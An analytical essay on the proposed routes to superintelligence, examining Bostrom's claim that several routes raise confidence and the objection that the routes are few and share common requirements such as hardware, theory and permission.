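# Routes to superintelligence and whether they are independent

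## What superintelligence means and which routes to it are proposed

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general cognitive domains. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a similar idea, the "ultraintelligent machine", which could surpass any person in every intellectual activity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, credits Good as perhaps the first to state the essentials, but does not confine the idea to machines. He discusses five routes: artificial intelligence, the emulation of a human brain in software, the enhancement of biological brains, the linking of brains to computers, and better networks and organisations. He argues that having several routes should raise our confidence that one of them will succeed. Critics reply that the routes are few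 and tend to succeed or fail together.

### What counts as superintelligence

The definition excludes ordinary computers by specifying many general domains. Yorick Wilks, an AI researcher and sharp critic of the book, points out in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019) that computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains such as arithmetic and chess. He adds that Bostrom himself concedes the definition is vague. Its wording also varies. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (Grace, 2014), a set of notes for an online group that read the book chapter by chapter, gives a version in which the intellect must greatly exceed human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This version covers a wider range of domains, but neither specifies how much "greatly" means.

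The vagueness is harmless for most purposes, but it matters for groups of people. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The definition left open what the intellect was made of, so it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, he wrote, they are not intellects and they do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 he had broadened the definition to include groups, which allowed better organisations to count as a possible route to superintelligence.

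The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom never settles what intelligence is and uses three quite different conceptions of it. If so, people could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent. The objection matters less for whether the routes share obstacles, which researchers can study without a finished theory of intelligence.

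### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes Bostrom's example of an emulated brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological one and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is roughly right, since five hours at that speed would contain 50,000 hours of thought, or nearly six years without sleep. Wilks objects that speed alone cannot be enough, because very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent, but Bostrom's definition starts from a system that already has the whole range of human intellectual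 abilities. Wilks's stronger objection is that a fast mind would not move its owner's hands any faster. A speed superintelligence that had to wait for a laboratory experiment would gain little except more time to think.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present group across many very general domains. It suits problems with parts that can be solved in parallel and checked separately. The internet and its users could become one if the network grew far more capable. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, existing corporations come closer to this form than to the other two, but Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than present human groups.

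Quality superintelligence, the hardest form to picture, is a mind at least as fast as ours and vastly smarter in kind, able to do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. The usual example is the gap between humans and other animals, because a chimpanzee could not prove a theorem even if it had a thousand years.

Bostrom holds that any of the three forms could, given time, develop the technology for the other two. Wilks finds this odd. He says that faster processors have not by themselves made AI better, and that the gains came from better theories and algorithms and from greater capacity. The disagreement affects how one counts routes. If Bostrom is right, a route that reaches one form eventually reaches all three, whereas on Wilks's view a route could produce greater speed without leading to the other forms.

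### Weak superintelligence

Some routes may lead only to weak superintelligence, which is intelligence somewhat beyond the best humans so far but far below what machines might reach. For example, *SRG 4*, another set of notes from the reading group, reports the book's claim that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, biological enhancement may produce this weak form on its own, while artificial intelligence and brain emulation can lead to the full one.

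The argument that machines could become more intelligent than biological brains starts with hardware. *Superintelligence 5* cites Bostrom's figures that electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. A computer also need not fit inside a skull. Software adds the ability to copy a digital mind and to edit it easily without damaging it. In an article for The Conversation, Bostrom concludes that the limits of information processing are far higher in machines than in a biological cortex, however enhanced.

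These figures describe parts, though, and a mind built from faster parts need not be proportionally smarter. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Brundage's (2015) *Taking superintelligence seriously*, suspects that exponentially growing complexity may be a barrier for both machines and humans. He notes that whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours but are not superintelligent. If he is right, we might one day have computers as smart as people, with quicker access to far more knowledge, but nothing beyond that. Bengio offers this as an informed guess and says that nobody can yet do better than guess.

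"Weak" here describes a mind's level of ability, not what it is made of. The Alignment Forum glossary instead uses "strong superintelligence" for any superintelligence whose design does not follow the architecture of the human brain.

### The five routes

Artificial intelligence research could create superintelligence in software instead of altering human brains. Researchers might work from first principles, imitate evolution through brute-force computational search, or borrow principles from the brain without copying any particular brain, an approach called neuromorphic AI. The resulting machine mind might be very unlike ours.

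Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in detail and running a working model of it on a computer. In Bostrom's sketch, technicians preserve a brain, for example by freezing it, then slice it thinly and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Software extracts a map of the brain's connections from the scans, and a computer runs that map together with models of how each type of neuron behaves. The result would be a digital mind resembling the original person's, or a cruder, distorted version of it. Faster hardware could turn it into a speed superintelligence.

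Cognitive enhancement raises the mental ability of biological humans by genetic, medical or other means. Better nutrition gives modest gains. The most ambitious proposal is iterated embryo selection, in which laboratories select the best embryos, grow sperm and eggs from their stem cells, and repeat the selection on the next round of embryos. This would produce people of unusual or unprecedented ability.

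A brain-computer interface passes signals directly between a brain and a computer. Its advocates hope it will give people a computer's perfect recall and fast arithmetic. Bostrom lists it as a possible route to superintelligence but thinks it is unlikely to succeed.

The last route, networks and organisations, improves the connections between minds rather than the minds themselves. Faster communication, better incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures and better ways of pooling information make a group more capable, as language, writing and printing did in the past. If taken far enough, these improvements would produce a collective superintelligence.

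The count of five depends on how the routes are grouped. Bostrom's article for The Conversation also lists five, but it counts brain-inspired, mathematical and brute-force AI separately, adds emulation, combines genetic enhancement with institutional reform, and omits brain-computer interfaces. Splitting one technology into three makes a list longer. How much the extra entries add depends on whether one of them could still succeed after another had failed.

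### Independence and common causes

Suppose a house has two burglar alarms. If each runs on its own battery, finding one dead gives the owner no reason to doubt the other. If both run on one power supply, finding one dead gives the owner reason to suspect the supply, and therefore the other alarm. The shared supply is a common cause, a single condition that makes both alarms work or fail together. The second alarm still protects the house if the first one's sensor breaks, but not if the power is cut.

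Routes to superintelligence are independent if learning that one has failed does not change the probability that another succeeds. Routes that use different technologies can still be dependent. For example, a computer program and an emulated brain both need powerful hardware, so a permanent stall in computing would hold back both, while cheap and abundant computing would help both.

Whether the failure of one route makes the others less likely to succeed depends on why it failed. If brain emulation failed because microscopes remained too slow to scan a whole brain, we would learn little about the prospects of artificial intelligence, which does not need the scan. If it failed because no digital computer could reproduce what brains do, the prospects of AI would look worse too, although AI might still reach superintelligence by methods that brains do not use.

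Routes can also affect one another directly, rather than through a shared condition. Bostrom expects smarter humans to make faster progress in computer science, which would bring machine superintelligence closer.

### Possible, eventual and dated arrival

People often conflate three claims about superintelligence: that it is possible, that it will arrive eventually, and that it will arrive by a given date. Arrival by 2050 would imply eventual arrival, which would imply possibility, but neither inference works in reverse.

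Superintelligence is possible only if nature and engineering allow it. The existence of human brains proves that human-level intelligence is possible, but not that anything far above it is, and it does not tell us how hard intelligence is to make. Bostrom warns against inferring that evolution had a good chance of producing intelligent life because it did so on Earth. A design can also be possible in theory but not in practice. Researchers can already write down a program, a mathematical model called AIXI, that would amount to a superintelligent agent if it had enough computing power, but Bostrom says the required amount is physically impossible.

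The claim that superintelligence will eventually arrive is a prediction about what people and institutions will actually do. In The Conversation, Bostrom calls human-level machine intelligence very likely, with superintelligence shortly after, provided that scientific and technological progress continues and no catastrophe destroys us first. This prediction has no deadline, which makes it hard to refute. Forecasters in the 1940s often expected intelligent machines in about twenty years, and the expected date has since receded, in Bostrom's phrase, "at a rate of one year per year". He replies that failed predictions do not show that AI is impossible or will never come. That is true, but he could say the same after any number of further failures, so his reply is not evidence that the machines will come.

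A forecast with a date is easier to prove wrong. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom made a case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033. In 2014 he said he had no strong opinion about the date, though he was still confident that it would arrive eventually. His book reports surveys of several expert groups, whose combined median answers gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He thought these numbers left too little probability for later dates. The surveys are now more than a decade old and are no guide to present opinion, but they show what needs checking in a dated forecast. Respondents were asked to assume no major disruption to science. They were estimating when a machine could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, which is well short of superintelligence, and they gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within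 thirty years. Because the question was about machines, the answers give no date for enhanced humans or better organisations.

An additional route can therefore support one of these claims without supporting another. A technology that could not mature before 2100 may make the eventual arrival of superintelligence more likely, but it does not make arrival by 2040 more likely. One workable route is enough to show that superintelligence is possible. How much several routes support the claims that it will arrive eventually and that it will arrive by a given date is an open question, because some of those routes may depend on the same conditions.

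## The case that several routes raise confidence

The idea that having several routes to superintelligence is itself a reason for confidence goes back at least to *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA symposium in 1993. Vinge (1993) lists four ways science might create greater-than-human intelligence: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He remarks in a parenthesis, without defending the inference, that having several ways is "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur".

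Vinge adds that the first three means depend largely on better computer hardware. He meant this as encouragement, since hardware had improved steadily for decades. From that trend he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. But the shared dependence limits how much confidence his list can add. If hardware stopped improving, only the fourth, biological means would be unaffected. The dates also come from the hardware trend, and nothing else in the list supports them.

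At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the computers of the time might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. Vinge conceded that if the minority was right, superhuman intelligence might never arrive.

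He also takes the alternatives to AI seriously. He groups networks and interfaces under the name "intelligence amplification" and thinks this is very likely a much easier route than AI alone, because it builds on human minds instead of starting from nothing. He suggests that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. Such tests cover a narrow range of tasks, so the example falls well short of superintelligence. Still, a list of alternatives adds more confidence when the alternatives are plausible on their own.

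### Chalmers on emulation and evolution

Vinge names routes without arguing in detail that any of them would work. A philosopher, David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives two arguments that people will create human-level AI, by which he means AI at least as intelligent as an average human. His emulation argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
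3. If we emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is something, such as a disaster or a ban, that keeps people from using an ability they have.

Chalmers supports the first premise from biology. Every organ appears to be a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, and the brain seems to be no exception. For the second premise, he holds that we can simulate the physics of any machine as closely as we like, but this shows only that emulation is possible in principle. For the claim that it will come "before long", he relies on the looser observation that science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. The third premise is nearly true by definition, since an emulation would behave roughly as a human does, and Chalmers counts a system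 that behaves intelligently as intelligent.

Philosophers have attacked all three premises. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers answers that an AI need not be a conventional computer. If Penrose is right that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, engineers could build artificial systems that use the same processes. This reply supports AI in general more than it supports whole brain emulation, which depends on a computer.

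John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulated brain might have no mind or intelligence. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. He takes more seriously the view that something nonphysical affects what the brain does, so the brain is not wholly mechanical. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

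The evolutionary argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, we can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. An opponent can answer that evolution needed an enormously complex history or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers responds by rewriting both premises to specify that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise easier to accept, but a sceptic can then raise the question of luck against the first. As Bostrom warns, we cannot infer how probable the evolution of intelligence was from the fact that it happened on Earth.

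The two arguments together are stronger than either alone, because different discoveries would undermine them. Engineers could still copy human brains even if intelligence had evolved only through extraordinary luck, and if brains proved too intricate to copy, they could still evolve programs through variation and selection. But discovering that thought depends partly on something nonphysical would undermine both arguments.

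Chalmers adds machine learning and direct programming as ways to reach human-level AI, though he doubts the latter will succeed. Unlike Vinge, he does not treat the number of methods as a reason for confidence. He stresses that every method had so far proved surprisingly difficult, and that the failure of many reasonable predictions should change our expectations. In 2010 he put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

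### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers places superintelligence at least as far above the smartest human as that human is above a mouse, so human-level AI falls short of it. He argues in two stages that AI would progress from human level to superintelligence.

Chalmers thinks the step from human-level AI to AI smarter than any human depends on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all seem to qualify, since engineers can improve almost any program. Whole brain emulation does not clearly qualify, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is not a smarter one. Emulation could still help if researchers modified emulated brains or learned from them how thinking works, but Chalmers thinks some other method would be needed to go beyond human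 intelligence.

Whether emulation counts as a full route to superintelligence depends on whether greater speed alone counts as greater intelligence. Bostrom treats a very fast emulation as a speed superintelligence, so on his definition emulation can reach superintelligence by itself. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone is not extra intelligence, so for him emulation is a separate route only as far as human-level AI.

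Chalmers develops I. J. Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines to argue that smarter-than-human AI would lead to superintelligence. Suppose the first such AI exceeds its creators' intelligence by some amount, δ. Because it is more intelligent than they are, it can design a system that exceeds its own intelligence by at least δ. That system can do the same, and enough repetitions lead to superintelligence.

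The crucial assumption is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He notes that it might fail if, for example, a 10% gain in one generation led to only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%. Chalmers replies that the thesis only needs to hold for one type of AI over, say, a hundred generations. This makes the assumption more modest, but it is not evidence that any such type of AI exists.

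Chalmers also recognises a route that does not require AI, which is enhancing human brains through genes, drugs, surgery, education or implants. He expects this to be a first stage at best, because biological tissue limits speed and the brain's architecture may impose other limits. After 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers (2012) maintained his main thesis that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless specific conditions prevent them.

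### The routes as substitutes

After reviewing five routes in the second chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that their number makes eventual success more credible: "If one path turns out to be blocked, we can still progress." He treats the routes as substitutes, any one of which would be enough.

Bostrom does not think the routes are equally promising. AI will plausibly reach full superintelligence first, but fundamental uncertainties make it hard to tell how long that will take or how many obstacles remain. Whole brain emulation has some chance of being quicker, and he sees a strong case that it will eventually succeed because it needs mainly incremental engineering. In The Conversation he says that it would take very sophisticated technologies "but no new deep theoretical breakthrough". Cognitive enhancement is clearly feasible, especially through genetic selection, but it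 would be slow and would yield weak superintelligence at best. Brain-computer interfaces look unlikely to produce superintelligence. Better networks and organisations might produce a weak collective superintelligence in the long run, but he thinks they are more likely to help indirectly, by gradually improving humanity's ability to solve problems.

AI therefore ranks first for speed but not for certainty. Bostrom is more confident that emulation would eventually work than that AI would. He is also more confident that enhancement would work, though it could not go as far.

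The best reason to treat the routes as substitutes is that they have different requirements. AI may need an insight into intelligence that nobody yet has. Emulation would not need that insight, because technicians could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. Embryo selection would not need it either. As Bostrom points out, it requires only a lot of data on which genes go with a trait, not a deep understanding of how those genes produce it. If AI research stalled because nobody found the insight, both of the other routes would still be open.

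That is a better reason for confidence than the fact that there are five routes, and it would still hold if there were fewer. Bostrom's analysis reduces the number somewhat. He says that a brain-computer interface able to speed up human thought substantially would need so much added machinery that it would amount to artificial general intelligence, and that an internet that became a single intellect would also be AI.

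An extra route raises our confidence of reaching superintelligence if it has some chance of succeeding where the others have failed. This alone does not show that superintelligence is likely, since the rise could be from 5% to 8%. Summaries of Bostrom's book can blur this difference. In *SRG 4*, Katja Grace first reports that many possible routes let us be more confident of getting there eventually, then writes in a recap that several routes suggest "we are likely to get there". *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, lists alternative routes among the grounds for thinking that a superintelligent system within this century is a serious possibility, though Bostrom's sentence about blocked paths gives no date.

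### The routes as steps

Bostrom has a similar argument in which biological enhancement is a step towards AI instead of a substitute for it. He says the feasibility of enhancement should make us more confident that machine intelligence is achievable, because enhanced scientists and engineers could make more and faster progress than present ones. Even if we were fundamentally unable to create machine intelligence, which he sees no reason to suppose, enhanced humans might still manage it. He invites the reader to imagine AI research in a world where the average person was as clever as Alan Turing or John von Neumann, and millions of people were far cleverer than any past genius.

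The argument depends on progress along one route helping with another, so the routes can't be independent. For example, if enhanced scientists would be better at building AI, then learning that enhancement had failed should make us less confident about AI.

The argument depends on enhanced scientists sometimes succeeding where unaided scientists would fail. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose unaided scientists have a 60% chance of eventually building a superintelligent AI. In the other 40% of cases, suppose enhancement becomes available half the time, and enhanced scientists then succeed 30% of the time. Enhancement adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points, which raises the total to 66%.

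The one-half is the chance that enhancement becomes available if unaided AI research fails. It would be lower if whatever stopped the AI research, such as a general collapse of science, also stopped enhancement. The argument therefore does not require the routes to be independent, but a common cause of failure would still weaken it.

The three-in-ten figure depends on why the unaided scientists failed. Chalmers thought in 2010 that the biggest bottleneck was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. If that was the obstacle, cleverer people might find them. But they could not build a machine that the laws of physics rule out, and if the obstacle was a ban, they might be no more willing than we are to break it.

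In *SRG 4*, Grace cites work by Robertson and colleagues showing that cognitive performance predicts differences in later occupational outcomes even among students in the top 1% for quantitative ability. This suggests that ability continues to matter near the top of the present human range, but the argument goes further. A successful career is not the same as solving a problem that no one else has solved, and we cannot learn much about minds beyond the human range from a study of existing people.

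One member of Grace's reading group rewrote Good's argument with an "ultraintelligent person" in place of the machine and asked whether it still worked. Another replied that no individual, however clever, would have time to master every field. Bostrom's scenario largely avoids this problem, because millions of enhanced people could specialise. A third member suggested that a wasp might far surpass other wasps in every intellectual task and still be unable to build a simple computer. This objection is harder to answer, because nobody knows how much intelligence it takes to design a superintelligent machine.

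Enhancement that falls short of superintelligence would fail as a substitute, but it could still succeed as a step if it made scientists clever enough to build a superintelligent machine. Better organisations could help in the same way, which is why Bostrom can value them as enablers while doubting that they will become superintelligent themselves. But if no machine can ever be superintelligent, steps towards one would achieve nothing. That would leave enhanced people and better organisations as substitutes, and Bostrom expects those to reach only the weak form of superintelligence.

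Bostrom says that enhanced scientists would make both "more" and "faster" progress. If they could solve problems that would otherwise never be solved, superintelligence would be more likely to arrive eventually. If they only sped up research that would have succeeded anyway, it would arrive sooner but be no more likely to arrive eventually, unless a catastrophe would otherwise have come first. Both effects would be slow to appear, since an enhanced child would need at least twenty years to grow up. In 2014, Bostrom thought genetic enhancement was unlikely to have a significant impact on society before the middle of the century. Genetically enhanced scientists therefore add almost nothing to the case for superintelligence by 2040.

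## The objection that the routes are few and depend on one another

Bostrom's argument works only if some routes could still succeed after others had failed. In October 2014, a member of Katja Grace's reading group doubted this in the comments on *SRG 4*. Grace had listed the book's main claims so far, including that having several routes makes success likely, and asked readers whether they disagreed with any. The member replied, "There aren't really many paths, and they are not independent."

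The commenter gave reasons for thinking the routes are few, but did not explain why they would depend on one another. They argued that organisations probably cannot become much more superintelligent than they already are, and that cognitive enhancement and brain-computer interfaces have limits too. That leaves AI and emulated brains, and the commenter doubted that even those would succeed.

The objection seems to have no standard statement, and reviewers of Bostrom's book mostly discussed other issues. Brundage lists the routes without asking whether they are independent. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* lays out Bostrom's argument premise by premise, but attacks his concept of intelligence. The detailed case for dependence below is therefore a reconstruction of what a critic could say, except where it cites a source.

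Whether the routes are few and whether they depend on one another should be tested separately, because one could be true without the other. Two routes with nothing in common could justify more confidence than ten that could all fail for the same reason.

### Counting the routes

The commenter reduces the five routes to two by asking how far each could go. Bostrom has similar doubts about the other three, so the remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as success. If weak superintelligence counts, enhancement stays on the list, and organisations might too.

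The number of routes also depends on how an author divides them. Bostrom's five differ in what would become superintelligent: a machine, a copied brain, a biological brain, a brain joined to a computer, or a group.

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth 2017) compares three routes to human-level AI: designing it from scratch, borrowing key features of the brain's architecture (neuromorphic AI), and emulating a particular person's brain. Eth acknowledges other routes but leaves them out. He also mentions simulating a generic human brain, which he places between neuromorphic AI and emulation. This suggests that his three routes are points on a scale of similarity to the human brain, and that one could pick out any number of routes along it.

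*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum 2016) draws heavily on Bostrom's chapter but groups the routes differently. It divides "seed AI", an AI that can improve itself until it becomes superintelligent, into two main types, AI of novel design and whole brain emulation. Neuromorphic AI and an internet that "wakes up" fall under separate branches of novel design. The paper treats human enhancement as a safety measure that might help people keep up with AI, not as a route, and its examples are brain-computer interfaces and mind uploading. Uploading is another name for emulation, so the same technology appears both as a way to build a superintelligence and as a defence against one.

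None of these classifications is wrong. Bostrom wanted to survey every route, Eth wanted to compare the technologies behind three of them, and Barrett and Baum wanted to model how self-improving AI could cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum also include catch-all branches for designs that nobody has identified, so even their shorter list is open-ended.

The counting problem weakens any argument that relies on the number five, but it does not show that there are few real alternatives. Calling emulation a kind of AI does not give it any new way to fail. It would still need a brain scan but not a theory of how intelligence works.

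Experts have also disagreed about which routes belong on the list. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and respondents could choose more than one. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence chose whole brain emulation, but nobody among the hundred most cited authors in AI did. The groups' other answers were very similar. The survey is more than a decade old, and because it asked about the largest contribution, respondents who left out emulation might still have thought it possible. But a reader who agreed with the most cited authors would have little reason to count emulation as a serious alternative.

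### Splitting artificial intelligence

Bostrom counts AI as one route, but an author who wanted a longer list could also divide it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes four ways AI might progress from human level to superintelligence. Developers could scale up existing kinds of system or discover a new paradigm. AI could also speed up the research that improves it, or large numbers of AI systems could become superintelligent collectively.

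All four routes start from human-level AI, so all four fail if nobody builds it. They also overlap, and Genewein and colleagues say that they may happen in parallel. The growth in computing power that the researchers expect would allow larger training runs, supply more systems for collectives and help drive self-improvement.

But the split still matters, because a new paradigm might work even if making present systems larger stopped making them smarter. *Paths to high-level machine intelligence*, an online post that maps disagreements about when such AI might arrive, similarly divides the routes by method. One route is present deep learning, the training of large neural networks, plus ordinary advances. Another combines statistical methods with symbolic ones, which work with explicit rules and concepts. The post treats hardware progress separately, which makes sense because every method needs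 hardware.

Methods can also differ in what they need. Bostrom points out in The Conversation that massive amounts of hardware could to some extent substitute for deep mathematical insight. A brute-force search for intelligent programs might therefore succeed where careful design had failed, if computing became cheap enough. A mathematical approach might succeed if researchers gained the insight but lacked the hardware for such a search.

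Some people who follow AI closely reply that researchers could once list many plausible designs, but the ones that worked turned out to be variants with the same simple core: a large neural network, a great deal of data, and further training by trial and reward. On this view, the details of the architecture mattered much less. They would be surprised if there were several essentially different ways to achieve general intelligence, though they admit that "essentially different" is hard to define.

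If the objection is right, the many approaches are different ways of searching for the same thing. Ten companies drilling in different parts of an oilfield are more likely to strike oil than one company, but if the field is dry they all fail. Similarly, more approaches to AI would make it more likely that somebody finds a workable method, but no more likely that such a method exists. The objection is also easier to accept in hindsight, because failed approaches are forgotten, and some of them may have failed only for lack of money or computing power.

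### Routes that contain other routes

The second half of the objection is that the routes depend on one another. The clearest case would be a route that includes another as a part.

If Bostrom is right that a very powerful brain-computer interface would amount to human-level AI, the interface route would fail whenever the AI route failed, so it would be no use as a backup. The same would be true of an organisation that relied on superintelligent software.

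Members of Grace's group argued about a less extreme case, a team of humans with better and better weak AI. One member told the original commenter that such a team's intelligence has no upper limit. Someone answered that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first member replied that AI alone would have large gaps, while humans and AI together would be at least human level at everything.

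That reply has some force, because superintelligence requires great ability across many domains. An AI that far surpassed people at mathematics and engineering but could not judge what people wanted might meet the definition only as part of a team with people. Mixed organisations could therefore succeed where AI had partly failed. They would help much less if AI had failed completely, and the claim that they have no upper limit assumes that weak AI will keep improving.

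Bostrom expects that attempts to emulate a brain would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before they produced even a crude emulation. An unfinished emulation project could therefore help AI succeed. But neither route contains the other, because a finished emulation would not need neuromorphic AI as a component and could work even if every attempt at neuromorphic AI had failed.

### Shared premises

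Two routes can also depend on the same assumption about minds. Emulation and AI can both work only if a computer can do what intelligence requires. Emulation also requires the computer to reproduce whatever makes human brains intelligent, whereas an AI program might work quite differently.

A proof that no digital computer can reproduce human thought would weaken the case for emulation more than the case for AI. It would not affect genetic enhancement or organisations made up of people, because neither requires a computer to reproduce human thought.

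Every route also assumes that there is room for intelligence above the present human level. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepts this in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book. He thinks human brains are nowhere near the most intelligent arrangement of matter and energy that physics allows. Yoshua Bengio, however, suspects that growing complexity may be a barrier for machines and humans alike. Both could be right, because much greater intelligence could be physically possible but hard to reach.

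However, the routes depend on different kinds of improvement being possible. Enhancement requires biological brains that think better than any so far. Emulation could produce superintelligence by running an ordinary human mind very fast, at least on Bostrom's definition, and organisations could become superintelligent by combining many ordinary minds. A limit on how clever a single mind can be would therefore not necessarily block every route.

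Bengio's barrier would be harder to avoid because it concerns the problems as well as the minds. Suppose each new element in a problem doubled the work needed to solve it. A mind running ten thousand times faster could then handle only about thirteen more elements in the same time, since 2¹³ is 8,192. Ten thousand minds sharing the work perfectly would do no better. If most important problems were like this, extra speed and extra minds would both achieve much less than one might expect. But many problems are not like this, and for others a rough solution is good enough.

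Barrett and Baum make a similar assumption explicit in their model. It includes two separate conditions: that self-improving AI can become superintelligent, and that somebody builds a seed AI. If the first condition is false, it makes no difference whether the seed AI is an emulation or a new design. They cite Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, who think it far from certain that people could ever create human-level AI, or that such an AI could create more intelligent successors. This part of the model leaves out human enhancement, so it does not show that enhancement would fail too.

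### Shared inputs

Routes can also compete for the same technologies or be delayed by the lack of them. Eth identifies five trends behind his three routes: AI research, computing hardware, neuroscience, nanotechnology, and tiny probes that could record activity inside a living brain. Hardware is the only one that all three routes directly require. AI designed from scratch also needs AI research, while neuromorphic AI and emulation both need neuroscience.

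Neuromorphic AI and emulation both need neuroscience, but Eth says that neuromorphic AI requires more understanding of general principles, while emulation requires more knowledge of details. He argues that emulation will probably need the probes as well, because much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells and can behave differently outside a living brain. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom disagree, and propose combining large-scale scanning of preserved brains with laboratory experiments on neurons. If Eth is right and nobody builds the probes, emulation will probably fail, but neuromorphic AI could still succeed by using general principles learned in other ways.

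Progress on one input also speeds progress on the others. Researchers can test algorithms faster on better hardware and use better algorithms to help design chips. Neuroscientists can use both to model the brain. A slowdown in AI research could therefore delay emulation somewhat, even though emulation does not directly require that research.

The routes differ in how much computing power they need. Eth expects emulation to need more than neuromorphic AI, because an emulation has to simulate many details of brain function. If computing power stopped growing at a level between the two, neuromorphic AI could succeed and emulation could not. The failure of emulation for lack of computing power would therefore be fairly weak evidence about neuromorphic AI, but the failure of neuromorphic AI for the same reason would be strong evidence that emulation would fail too.

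AI can also make up for slow hardware in ways that emulation may not be able to. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, investment in hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of AI algorithms by about 3. Together, these increase "effective compute" by a factor of about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. If hardware stopped improving and the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow by a factor of about 7.5 a year. Investment cannot grow at that rate indefinitely, and they stress that each estimate is uncertain. But a more efficient way to train an AI would not necessarily reduce the computing power needed to run a faithful copy of a brain, so a stall in hardware would probably set back emulation more than AI.

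The routes also depend on permission, which need not affect them all equally. Barrett and Baum suggest that review boards with the power to stop risky projects might work better against neuromorphic AI, which could require large dedicated projects, than against an AI that emerged from existing networks. Embryo selection would face different obstacles. A member of Grace's group thought that many groups would denounce whoever funded it, and that people would have to be willing to use it.

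### What each route needs

The table below compares Bostrom's five routes against these requirements. For AI and emulation, the entries on computing, brain science and theory mostly follow Eth and Bostrom. The other entries are judgements based on how each route is supposed to work.

| Route | Must computers be able to do what minds do? | What room must there be above the present level? | Much more computing power? | A theory of intelligence? | Detailed brain science? | Other needs |
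|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Yes, but not in the way brains do it | Machine minds that are better or much faster than ours | Yes | Probably, unless scale or search can replace it | Only for neuromorphic AI | AI research |
| Whole brain emulation | Yes, and in enough detail to copy a brain | Much faster minds, if speed counts | Yes, probably a great deal | No | Yes | Brain scanning and software to interpret the scans |
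| Cognitive enhancement | No | Better biological brains | No | No | No, for genetic selection | Genetic data, reproductive technology, time for children to grow up |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Only for the computer's share of the work | Better thinking by brain and computer together | Depends on the computer's share | Depends on the computer's share | Yes | Safe implants |
| Networks and organisations | Not if the members are people | Groups far more capable than any today | Some | No | No | Better institutions and communication |

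No technical requirement applies to all five routes. The column about room above the present level comes closest, but its entries differ, and a discovery that ruled out one might not rule out others. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that all the routes must fail together, but more plausible if it means only that they are not independent, since several requirements appear in more than one row.

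The table leaves out conditions that any advanced technology needs, such as a working economy and a society that continues to pay for research. If one of these conditions failed, even routes with no technology in common could fail together. How much this matters depends on how likely the conditions are to fail.

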